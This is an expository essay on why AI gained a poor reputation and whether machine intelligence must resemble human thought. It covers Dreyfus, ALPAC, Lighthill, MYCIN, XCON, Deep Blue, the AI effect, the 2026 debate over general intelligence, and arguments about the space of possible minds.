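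Fringe consciousness is awareness of things outside the focus of attention. A chess player may notice that a rook looks undefended and only then start working out moves against it. Chess programs found their moves by counting through the possibilities, and Dreyfus argued that the player's noticing was not a rapid version of this process. Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to see which features of a problem matter. Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to understand a remark without first eliminating every other meaning. Someone on a canoe trip who hears "Let's stop at the bank", for example, will head for the shore and probably never think of money.

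Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that programmers could handle the two that did not need these abilities. He thought significant progress on the other two would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which "the only existing prototype is the little-understood human brain".

Dreyfus comes close to the mistake that Whitby describes, since he did demand that machines process information as people do. But his evidence was about the programs' results. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, lists the four areas where Dreyfus saw progress stalling: game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. Dreyfus used human-likeness to explain why the programs had stalled and how they could be improved. He may have been wrong that only human methods would work, but that claim is about how to build capable machines and does not depend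 on a misunderstanding of what AI was for.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus also argued against researchers who had no interest in simulating people. He distinguished the claim that people think by following rules from the weaker claim that rules could reproduce what people do. A cyclist does not solve equations to stay upright, but a physicist can write equations that describe how the cyclist balances, and a machine might use them. Dreyfus rejected the weaker claim too, at least for everyday intelligence. Rules have to be applied in particular situations, and he thought people could tell what was relevant in a situation only because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in the world.

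Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, replied in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of a series of fallacies. One was to treat his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Papert also defended Simon against charges he considered defamatory, and thought Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was entirely muddled.

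The objection about imagination is a good one, because failing to think of a method does not prove that none exists. Dreyfus had therefore not proved his case, but it does not follow that GPS and similar programs were on the way to general intelligence. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the workshop that launched AI, also had doubts. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, he suggested that efficient machines for pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed.

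Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 paper expecting to side with its critics but found it largely correct about the methods of its day. He also found that AI researchers who replied to it often misrepresented it. The later history is mixed for Dreyfus. In 2024 Wollowski wrote that neural networks outperformed people in all four areas except problem solving, and one of Google's models has since reached a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad. These networks run on digital computers, so if Dreyfus meant that no digital computer could do such things, he was wrong. Muehlhauser thinks he meant computers running the symbolic programs of the time, and those programs did stall.

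### ALPAC and the cost of translation

The first official verdict came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) and had little to do with philosophy. The US National Academy of Sciences set up the committee in 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to advise three government bodies that funded research on machine translation. Over ten years the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects. Much of the work was on translating Russian scientific papers into English.

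ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) said that research on automatic language processing could be justified either as science or by its practical benefits. Since most of the funding had a practical motive, ALPAC studied the cost, quality and speed of translation.

They quoted output in which one system had rendered the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics" and another had turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". They also reported a test in which people read Russian documents in different translations. Readers were 21% slower with unedited machine translations of physics texts than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When human editors had corrected the machine translations, readers were still 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower.

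The editing also cost money. The US Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with human editing, compared with $40 for in-house translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better and faster work. It had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month, so there was no shortage of translators to justify using machines.

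ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". It described the original goal as English "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist", which meant that the output had to seem human. But a clumsy translation that scientists could read easily, at half the price, would have met the committee's practical tests, whatever method the machine used.

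The committee also wanted the science to continue. It thought that work on machine translation had taught linguists a great deal, and Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics. Nelson (1967), reporting for the journal *Science*, still thought that the committee might leave machine translation with "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". The effect on the field was severe because, as the historian of machine translation Hutchins (1996) points out, most funded research on language processing at the time was aimed at full-scale translation.

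Muehlhauser quotes a standard AI textbook as saying that the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Nelson's article suggests that the cancellation was not immediate, because it lists a CIA project among the few still running.

### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, then sorted the field into three categories and judged each by a different standard.

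Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at particular tasks. Lighthill compared its results with those of ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system built with conventional control technology already landed large aircraft better than human pilots, and the regulator had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. AI laboratories had produced no pattern-recognition programs with comparable results.

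Research in Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Human-likeness mattered more here than elsewhere in AI, because it was essential that the work resemble living creatures. Lighthill asked whether the models took proper account of biological and psychological data. He thought the results were respectable, though disappointing compared with early hopes, and he wanted the research to continue.

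Lighthill was harshest about category B, whose B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It included programs for common-sense problem solving and conversation, as well as machines with cameras and mechanical hands. He thought this work was worthwhile mainly for what it could contribute to the other two categories, and that it had contributed little. He also speculated that men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

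Lighthill's more serious complaint was that programs succeeded when their programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject, but failed when they were supposed to work on many kinds of problems. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* choices at each step and must look *r* steps ahead, there are *n*ʳ possible sequences. With ten choices at each step, a computer that checks a million sequences a second can check every six-step sequence in one second. Twelve steps take it more than eleven days, and eighteen take over 30,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time.

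Even Terry Winograd's program, which Lighthill admired most, ran into this difficulty. It could converse in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but the conversation was slow and required a large computer and very sophisticated programming. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the program to a much wider subject.

He also judged the researchers by their predictions. Some of them had written to him in 1972 about the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, and he thought it wise to check how earlier forecasts had turned out. He concluded that a general-purpose program that could mimic human problem solving "seems as remote as ever". The word "mimic" gives Whitby some support, but nearly all of Lighthill's evidence concerned the range of problems that programs could solve, and he did not compare the steps they took with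 those people take.

In their replies, McCarthy and Sutherland objected that Lighthill had left out AI's own purpose. Sutherland said that the B should stand for basic research, which aimed to discover the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that the failure of wild forecasts did not reduce the value of what researchers had found. McCarthy thought the aircraft comparison unfair, because radio signals guided the landing system to a clear, straight runway. He said that landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it would require AI.

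These replies effectively rebut the charge that category B had no purpose, but McCarthy conceded much of the rest. He admitted that the inventors of some general schemes, including GPS, had believed that any problem-solving ability would fit their scheme and had published predictions on that basis, and that "regrettably they were mistaken". He rated AI's progress up to then as only moderate. He also said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, which makes their early forecasts harder to excuse.

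### Was there a first AI winter?

Many accounts say that these verdicts brought on the first "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest from about 1974 to 1980. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh doubts that this collapse happened. He found that membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s.

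Membership figures measure interest in a field, which can grow even when money is short. Haigh allows that a few elite American laboratories may have suffered. But he finds it unclear whether Lighthill had anything to do with that, because in 1973 Congress barred the laboratories' main sponsor, the Pentagon's research agency, from funding work without a direct military use. Muehlhauser notes that Nils Nilsson, one of the field's own historians, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

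The damage was clearer in Britain. An overview published with the online text of the Lighthill Report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Haigh adds that the council had commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's AI laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the most famous judgment against AI arose from a dispute over one laboratory, though Lighthill called his report independent.

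Historians agree much more about the slump that began in the late 1980s, after companies lost faith in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. According to Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Whitby was writing only four years after that low point, so the poor reputation he set out to explain may have come as much from the commercial collapse as from philosophers' arguments.

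### How far Whitby's explanation holds

The critics of 1965 to 1973 applied several standards, and human-likeness was the main one in only some cases.

| Verdict | Main standard | Role of human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972 | Progress on games, problems, translation and pattern recognition | Large: he thought further progress required human ways of processing information |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Cost, speed and quality | Small: the English had to be useful, by any method |
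| Lighthill on automation (A) | Performance against ordinary engineering | None |
| Lighthill on brain studies (C) | Value to psychology and neurobiology | Large, but the verdict was fairly favourable |
| Lighthill on robots (B) | Generality, promises kept and value to the other two categories | Some: the programs were meant to mimic human abilities |

Whitby's explanation fits Dreyfus best, but only partly. It does not fit ALPAC, whose members would have welcomed a cheap and accurate translating machine that worked nothing like a human translator. Lighthill treated a general program with human abilities as the field's long-term goal, but he objected that existing programs were narrow and that their developers' forecasts had failed.

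Whitby could reply that he was explaining a popular myth and not the findings of committees, and he does say that his subject is not anything Dreyfus or Brooks explicitly claimed. This makes his explanation hard to test, because he gives no evidence of what the public believed or where those beliefs came from. Many people plausibly expected humanoid robots and felt let down. They could have got that idea from science fiction or from Turing's readers, but also from Simon, who had promised machines that could do any human job. A reader disappointed by that promise might easily have gone from complaining that machines could not do what people do to complaining that they did not think as people do.

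Human-likeness was therefore one source of AI's bad name. Whitby cautiously calls it "one of the main reasons", which may be true of AI's popular reputation, but high costs, narrow programs and missed predictions mattered more in the official verdicts. Whitby gives the predictions one short paragraph, calling them "reprehensible and unfortunate".

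## Useful machines that were not counted as intelligent

Whitby thought AI's successes were easy to overlook because other industries had built the technology into their products, so people used it every day without thinking of it as AI. Three programs and one family of techniques from the 1970s to the 1990s provide a test of this claim. All did impressive work, and they resembled human thinkers to very different degrees.

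### MYCIN and the meningitis patients

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections. Its rules came from specialists in infectious disease. A typical rule listed a few facts about the patient, such as where a blood sample came from and how bacteria could have entered the body, and gave a degree of confidence that a particular organism was responsible.

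Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, in which it had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the cause. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed for the same patients from the same summaries, with no time limit and any books they liked. Together with MYCIN's prescriptions and those the patients had actually received, this made ten prescriptions for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

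| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 2 between them |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues, who included members of the MYCIN team, said the study's main limitation was its small number of cases. The mistakes were more informative than the ratings. Five of the nine human prescribers, including the two highest-rated faculty specialists, missed one patient's tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN did not, because it checked the risk factors for every disease in its rules, however rare.

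Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* attributes this to the time it took to enter data, the lack of personal computers and ethical worries. Amsterdam (2023), in *Limiting Antimicrobial Resistance with Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, attributes it to limits on how many rules could fit into clinical work. Neither explanation concerns whether MYCIN was intelligent, so its disuse is poor evidence that people refused to credit a machine with intelligence.

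John McCarthy questioned MYCIN's intelligence in a 1984 paper on expert systems and common sense. He pointed out that the program did not represent doctors, hospitals, or events happening over time. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before the course ended.

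The medical problem is still hard for newer systems. The review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found that language models agreed with specialists on antibiotic questions only about half the time. Agreement is a harsh measure, since MYCIN's judges often disagreed with one another. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists*, a 2026 study from Lima, had a blinded panel review the cases where physicians had disagreed with an AI tool. The panel preferred the tool's choice in most of them.

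### XCON and the price of its knowledge

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers in parts. McDermott's *R1* reports that a VAX-11 system typically had about 90 components, and that customers often ordered combinations that would not work or left out something essential. Technical editors checked each order by hand. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that they could not keep up and that many attempts to automate the job failed.

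John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, solved the problem with an expert system that DEC called XCON and used regularly from January 1980. In a simplified example, one rule adds a controller when an order includes a disk drive without one. The new controller then triggers another rule, which checks for a free slot in the cabinet. At each step the program recognised what to do next from the state of the order, so it had little need to try alternatives. An experienced editor might describe the job in a similar way.

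Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put DEC's savings from XCON at $25 million a year. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives the same figure and adds that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. This figure depends on what DEC would otherwise have spent and on whether the estimate subtracts the cost of maintaining the system. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest expense of any expert system, and XCON grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to 2,500 in 1984.

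XCON does not support Whitby's account very well, at least for the early 1980s. Polit says that its success gave DEC the image of a leading practitioner of AI and made AI respectable in industry. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, expected the fashion for expert systems to pass. It cited Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's planned computer and noticed that people first overrate such inventions and then undervalue them. INPUT saw the same cycle in the programming language COBOL and in database software, which nobody had ever taken for minds. Some of the later contempt for expert systems may therefore have been ordinary disappointment with a product.

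### Data mining

Putting expert knowledge into programs was expensive, so many researchers in the 1980s tried to build machines that could learn for themselves. Whitby says that they failed to build one that learned as effectively as people seem to. They did produce a variety of programs that could find general patterns in messy data. In the late 1990s companies combined these with easy-to-use interfaces and sold them as data mining.

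Suppose a bank wants to know which borrowers will default. An expert-system builder would interview the loan officers and write down their rules. A data-mining program might instead search 10,000 old loans for the yes-or-no question that best separates the repaid ones from the rest, such as whether the borrower had changed jobs within a year. It would then repeat the search within each group. The resulting rule may predict defaults well even if no loan officer has thought of it.

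Whitby compares this with Columbus, who set out for India and reached America. Researchers had aimed to copy a human ability, an aim he suggests was too human-centred from the start, but they produced a tool that works quite differently from a person. He also notes that a single data-mining package could combine symbolic methods, neural networks and programs modelled on evolution, although supporters of each method had dismissed the other methods as hopeless.

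This is a fair example of AI research that became useful under another name, but it is weaker evidence that the original goal was a mistake. In 2003 Whitby wrote that machine learning as first conceived had proved impossible. That now looks premature, since language models acquire a wide range of abilities from examples, although they need far more words than any child hears.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. This was thirty years later than Herbert Simon had forecast. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

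Deep Blue won mainly by search. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, it could analyse 200 million possible moves a second. At about three minutes a move, that comes to 36 billion. A typical position offers around 35 legal moves, so that would cover every sequence of six moves, three by each side, but not every sequence of seven. Lighthill had written about this combinatorial explosion. Chess programmers reduce it by pruning, which means the program skips the remaining replies to a move once it finds one that refutes it. In the best case, this doubles how far ahead the program can look. Deep Blue also had a library of openings and a scheme for scoring positions, both based partly on grandmaster Joel Benjamin's knowledge.

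No grandmaster plays like that, because people examine very few positions and rely on experience to choose them. Dreyfus's player, for example, simply notices an undefended rook. Benjamin's scoring scheme put some human judgement into the machine, but most of its work was calculation on a scale no person could attempt.

Kasparov nevertheless thought he had seen something human in Deep Blue's play. In the first game it made an illogical move that looked like desperation, and he could not see why a computer would panic. He reasoned that either IBM had cheated by letting a person intervene or the machine was capable of humanlike ingenuity. According to Distillations, this doubt preyed on him and contributed to his blunder in the last game. Years later Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, explained that the move was a glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made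 it play a random move.

Experts had their own reasons to be unimpressed by chess programs. McCarthy complained in a 1997 review that the programmers had pursued victories and learned less than they could have about intelligence, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

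### The AI effect

Many AI researchers saw remarks like Hofstadter's as part of a familiar pattern, the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics would say "that's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler put the idea more briefly around 1970. Hofstadter made his remark famous in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

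The popular wording is about what people call a branch of engineering. It describes how successful techniques, such as data mining, stop being called AI. The wording Tesler claimed is about intelligence itself. Taken as a definition, it would mean that no machine could ever be intelligent, because anything a machine managed to do would no longer count as intelligence.

Rodney Brooks gave another account in *Wired* in 2002: "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". After that, he said, people call it just a computation. On this account, people stop considering a machine intelligent once they understand how it works, whether or not it is successful. That fits Deep Blue, whose method is easy to explain. It fits language models less well, since critics dismiss them as "just" predicting words even though nobody can yet explain in detail how they do it.

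A definition of AI usually credited to Marvin Minsky makes people more likely to deny that useful machines are intelligent. *Building the Second Mind* (2012) gives it as the attempt to get computers to do things that people would consider intelligent if a person did them. MYCIN, XCON and Deep Blue all easily meet this definition. But a person who multiplied two ten-digit numbers in a second would also seem brilliant, and almost nobody calls a pocket calculator brilliant. A feat that is good evidence of intelligence in a person can be poor evidence in a machine, because the machine may have a way of doing it that people lack.

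Some of the criticism suggests prejudice. Critics dismissed expert systems as mere rule-following and Deep Blue as mere brute force. Yet XCON, an expert system, did very little searching, and Deep Blue's strength did not come from a list of expert rules. Someone who makes both complaints should be able to say what method would have been acceptable. If the answer is only "the way people do it", that person is judging machines by whether their inner workings resemble human thought, and should explain why that matters. Roger Schank, an AI researcher, described a related habit in *Where's the AI?* (1991). On what he called the "gee whiz" view, a program counts as AI only if it does something people didn't think a machine could do, so it stops counting as soon as they get used to it.

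### When a passed test stops being evidence

Hofstadter may have changed his mind because he found out that chess was a worse test than he had thought, rather than out of prejudice. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when such a change is reasonable. Let G be the claim that a machine has general intelligence, and W the event that it beats the world chess champion.

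P(G | W) = P(W | G) × P(G) / [P(W | G) × P(G) + P(W | not G) × P(not G)]

In this example with invented numbers, an observer in 1960 thinks there is a 5% chance that a future chess machine will have general intelligence. She thinks a machine with general intelligence would have a 50% chance of beating the champion, and a narrow machine would have a 1% chance. If she then learned only that the machine had won, her probability that it had general intelligence would rise from 5% to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%.

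By 1997 she has learned how well search works on fast hardware, so she gives a narrow machine an even chance of winning too. With the other numbers unchanged, the calculation becomes 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.475), which is 5%, so the win gives her no evidence of general intelligence. Passing a test stops counting as evidence once a narrow machine is as likely to pass as a general one.

Her reason for changing the figure for narrow machines matters. She knew about search and could have changed the figure before the match, whereas someone who raises it only because a machine has won, with no idea how a narrow machine could have done it, is assuming the conclusion. The change doesn't affect the figure for human players, because no human can check 200 million moves a second. It is therefore consistent to treat Kasparov's chess as a sign of a powerful mind and Deep Blue's as a sign of powerful hardware.

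Deep Blue was also narrow, which would have been a fair criticism even if chess did require deep thought. Distillations gives the hypothetical example of programmers asking Deep Blue to identify a face in a photograph. The article contrasts two views of intelligence. The psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to judge it by a person's combined abilities, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines it as achieving complex goals in complex environments. A program with one skill has no intelligence by Spearman's standard but may have some by Goertzel's, although the article notes that bacteria might also qualify under Goertzel's definition.

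Most of what was wrong with MYCIN came from its narrowness, as McCarthy's example of the cholera patient shows. For Deep Blue, the discovery about search matters as much as narrowness. Prejudice may have played a part in both cases, but the critics had good reasons available to them. The complaint about narrowness also has a clear remedy, which is a machine that can do many different things.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

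By 2026 that machine arguably existed, since a single language model could discuss meningitis, check a computer order and write a working program. That February, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that some current systems are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, summarised their case and drew quick replies from philosophers.

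Chen and his colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and accept that there is no exact threshold. They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way, combining evidence from different tests because no single test is decisive.

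Bayes' rule supports that last point, within limits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general system passes any given test 90% of the time and a narrow one 50%. A single pass is weak evidence of generality, since it is only 1.8 times as likely from a general system as from a narrow one. Ten passes in ten independent tests are about 357 times as likely, which would raise the probability that the system is general from 5% to about 95%. This calculation depends on the tests being independent. If a model's training data contained the questions and answers for all ten tests, that would explain every pass, and ten passes would be little more evidence of generality than one.

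The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to ignoring how a machine produces its answers. Like Block, he used the example of a huge look-up table. He also gave the example of shoppers, who can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but could no longer rely on a glance if they knew that many people were working hard to make convincing fakes. Likewise, he argued, knowing that a speaker is an unaided human being is proper evidence, and using it is not a bias. The same reasoning separates Kasparov from Deep Blue, and it seems right. In a later comment, Maudlin went further, saying that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being impossibly large. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and his colleagues dispute.

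Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, yet calls it anthropocentric to require a body, even though some human tasks involve controlling one. Will Conner thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals in new situations, and that the reply on this point was too brief. The comment grants that current models do not set their own goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

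According to the comment, slow learning does not mean less intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi replied that a child learns a language from so much less material than a model that they are probably doing different things. She may well be right, but a different way of learning counts against intelligence only if intelligence has to be acquired in the human way. Martin Peterson found the comment fairly convincing but noted that it was not a peer-reviewed paper. The replies were informal too, and Story admitted reading the piece quickly.

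Daily Nous readers also questioned the premise, usually shared by both sides, that humans have general intelligence. Chen and his colleagues assume this and set aside the view that nobody is generally intelligent, but Kenny Easwaran doubted that Turing would have made the same assumption. Turing proved that one machine can carry out any computation that any other can, given the right instructions, but it is unclear whether anything similar holds for intelligence. If it doesn't, humans are just another species with particular strengths, and "human-level" is a useful benchmark but not a natural boundary.

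### Choosing a standard to fit the purpose

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the expert-systems pioneer Hayes-Roth (1997) reviewed what had worked in AI and admitted that any such judgement depends on values. His own test was whether the field made steady progress. DEC's managers cared about correct orders, and a psychologist modelling chess players would have had little use for Deep Blue. The same machine can fairly be judged a success by one of these standards and a failure by another.

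Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, separate two standards that people often confuse. A human-level system does a task at least as well as people do, while a human-like one also shares their doubts, typical mistakes and spread of opinions. The researchers think human-likeness matters for AI that works closely with people, since a predictable partner is easier to work with. They think it also matters for simulating people in research, and for questions that no outside authority can settle, such as whether a joke is funny or an act is morally permissible. Copying human mistakes could do harm when proving theorems or predicting protein shapes.

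An experiment by Ying and colleagues suggests that many tests of human-likeness do not measure it. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks and showed them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, less than they would have by guessing. The sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was officially labelled "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model that matched every official answer would be less like a person than one that disagreed with many of them. Ying and colleagues propose comparing models with the whole range of human answers instead.

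In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, proposed the employment test as a standard for human-level AI. It measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A machine can pass using any way of thinking, but it cannot pass just by impressing a judge for five minutes. XCON would earn credit for one job, and MYCIN for less than one, because choosing an antibiotic is a small part of a doctor's work. Nilsson recommended building general systems that could learn new jobs as people do, rather than thousands of separate programs.

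The test has weaknesses as a measure of intelligence. A machine could be able to do a job that the law reserves for a licensed person, and jobs change once machines take over parts of them. But the test is close to what Simon promised in 1960, and it would have been a fair way to judge that promise.

In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued against human-like AI as an economic goal. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine can replace them, and income and influence shift towards whoever owns the machine. If the machine instead helps people do something they could not do before, they remain necessary and can insist on a share of the gains. He also thought replacement was a limited ambition. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job they knew, they would have had plenty of pottery and tunics with little labour, but no modern medicine. Yet he saw engineers,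 executives and governments leaning towards replacement, partly because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital.

"Human-like" here means able to replace a human, whether or not the machine thinks like one. XCON took over work from technical editors, and would have done so whatever its methods. DEC also built XSEL, a companion program that used similar techniques to help sales staff fit an order to a customer's needs. XCON replaced people while XSEL assisted them because DEC used the technology differently in each case.

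Partnerships between people and machines do not always last. In 1998 Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which human players consult computers, and for some years the mixed teams beat both people and machines playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

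## Arguments that machine thought need not resemble ours, and the replies

An employer can ignore how a machine thinks as long as its work is good, but anyone trying to predict what it will do next has more reason to care. There are four arguments that its thinking could be, or probably will be, unlike a person's. They draw on the philosophy of mind, the variety of possible minds, how AI is created, and the history of aviation. Some writers reply that any efficient thinker will arrive at many of the same ideas, or that AI picks up human ways of thinking from human writing.

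### One function, many mechanisms

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against identifying mental states with brain states. If pain were simply a particular state of the human brain, nothing without that sort of brain could feel it. Yet an octopus, with a very different nervous system, seems able to. Putnam concluded that what makes a state pain is its role: roughly, injury causes it, and it causes distress and attempts to escape. Any mechanism that fills the role will do. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and the argument extends easily to machines:

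1. What makes a process thinking is what it does, which includes how it responds to information and how it leads to action.
2. Different mechanisms can do the same thing.
3. So a machine could think without having anything like a brain.

Biology has many examples of different mechanisms doing the same thing. In an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas notes that insect and bird wings are made of completely different materials but serve the same purpose. Cells can also produce ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, by one chemical pathway that uses oxygen and another that does not.

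Some philosophers reject the claim that only the role matters. John Searle held that brains produce minds through their particular biological powers, so a simulated brain would not think, just as a simulated storm would not make anyone wet. This objection is stronger for pain than for arithmetic, because a simulated calculation still gives a real answer.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that a machine's thinking would differ from ours. If the machine's states had exactly the same roles as a person's, it would think as that person does, only in silicon. Similarly, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro noted that an aluminium corkscrew pulls a cork in the same way as a steel one, while a corkscrew with a pair of levers works differently from a simple screw. A new way of thinking likewise requires different steps, as when someone multiplies by logarithms instead of long multiplication.

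Agüera y Arcas accepts that function matters more than material. But he told Crockett that although language models learn very differently from people, the miracle is that they "converge with our own brains as much as they do". He thinks that brains and language models are both fundamentally predictors. Multiple realisability is compatible with this view, because it refutes only the claim that a thinking machine must work like a brain and gives no reason to expect that the machine will work differently.

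### The space of possible minds

Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that this space includes the animal minds on Earth, any minds on other planets, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Human minds take up a small part of it. Mind Matters (2022) quotes Sloman as rejecting the idea of "one major boundary between things with and without minds" in favour of many smaller divisions.

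Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used the same idea to criticise careless predictions. People can safely assume a good deal about a stranger, for example that he feels anger and speaks some language. LessWrong's *Mind design space* traces these shared traits to the pressures on our ancestors. Animals, plants and bacteria also share a much older inheritance. Yudkowsky's example is ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in all three and has hardly changed in two billion years. Once many genes depend on a gene, almost any mutation in it does damage. AI designs have no common ancestor that would force them to keep the same parts. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that the space of possible minds contains at least one mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property".

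The argument has three premises: human minds resemble one another because they share a history, the space of possible minds is vastly larger than the human part of it, and AI can come from anywhere in that space. If all three are true, nobody can assume that an AI will have human traits merely because it is intelligent.

The stronger claim that an AI will almost certainly be unlike us, because nearly all possible minds are, requires possible minds to be varied as well as numerous. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them, but infinitely many minds could differ only in which whole number each one remembers.

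Even a wide variety of possible minds would not settle whether the ones people build will resemble ours. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters, and almost all of them are gibberish. Yet nearly every page in a library is readable, because writers do not choose letters at random. Engineers are also selective: they pick a design, train it on particular data and keep the versions that customers find useful. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's essay for discussion, a reader called stcredzero asked about this smaller set, the AIs that people could discover or invent in the near future.

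To support a prediction, the argument also needs the premise that training tends to produce minds far from ours. The size of the space of possible minds doesn't establish that premise. Yudkowsky himself advised working out what a mind will do from how it is made, which is a good reason to look at how AI is made.

### Different origins

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that how similar two minds are depends partly on their basic design: how fast they work, how much they do at once, how they check for errors, and what shortcuts they use. It also depends on what they have learned and what they bother to do well. A shortcut makes sense only for a thinker with particular limits. A tourist may choose a restaurant because there is a queue outside. A machine that can read ten thousand reviews in a second doesn't need that rule, though it will have other limits and need other rules.

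Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI differs from us more deeply than any animal does. People find an octopus's goals hard to understand, but an octopus still has to find its way around, eat and mate. AI has no such needs and no evolutionary history, and it gets its goals from its makers. They conclude that AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far, and that we should expect it "to behave in ways radically different from familiar minds".

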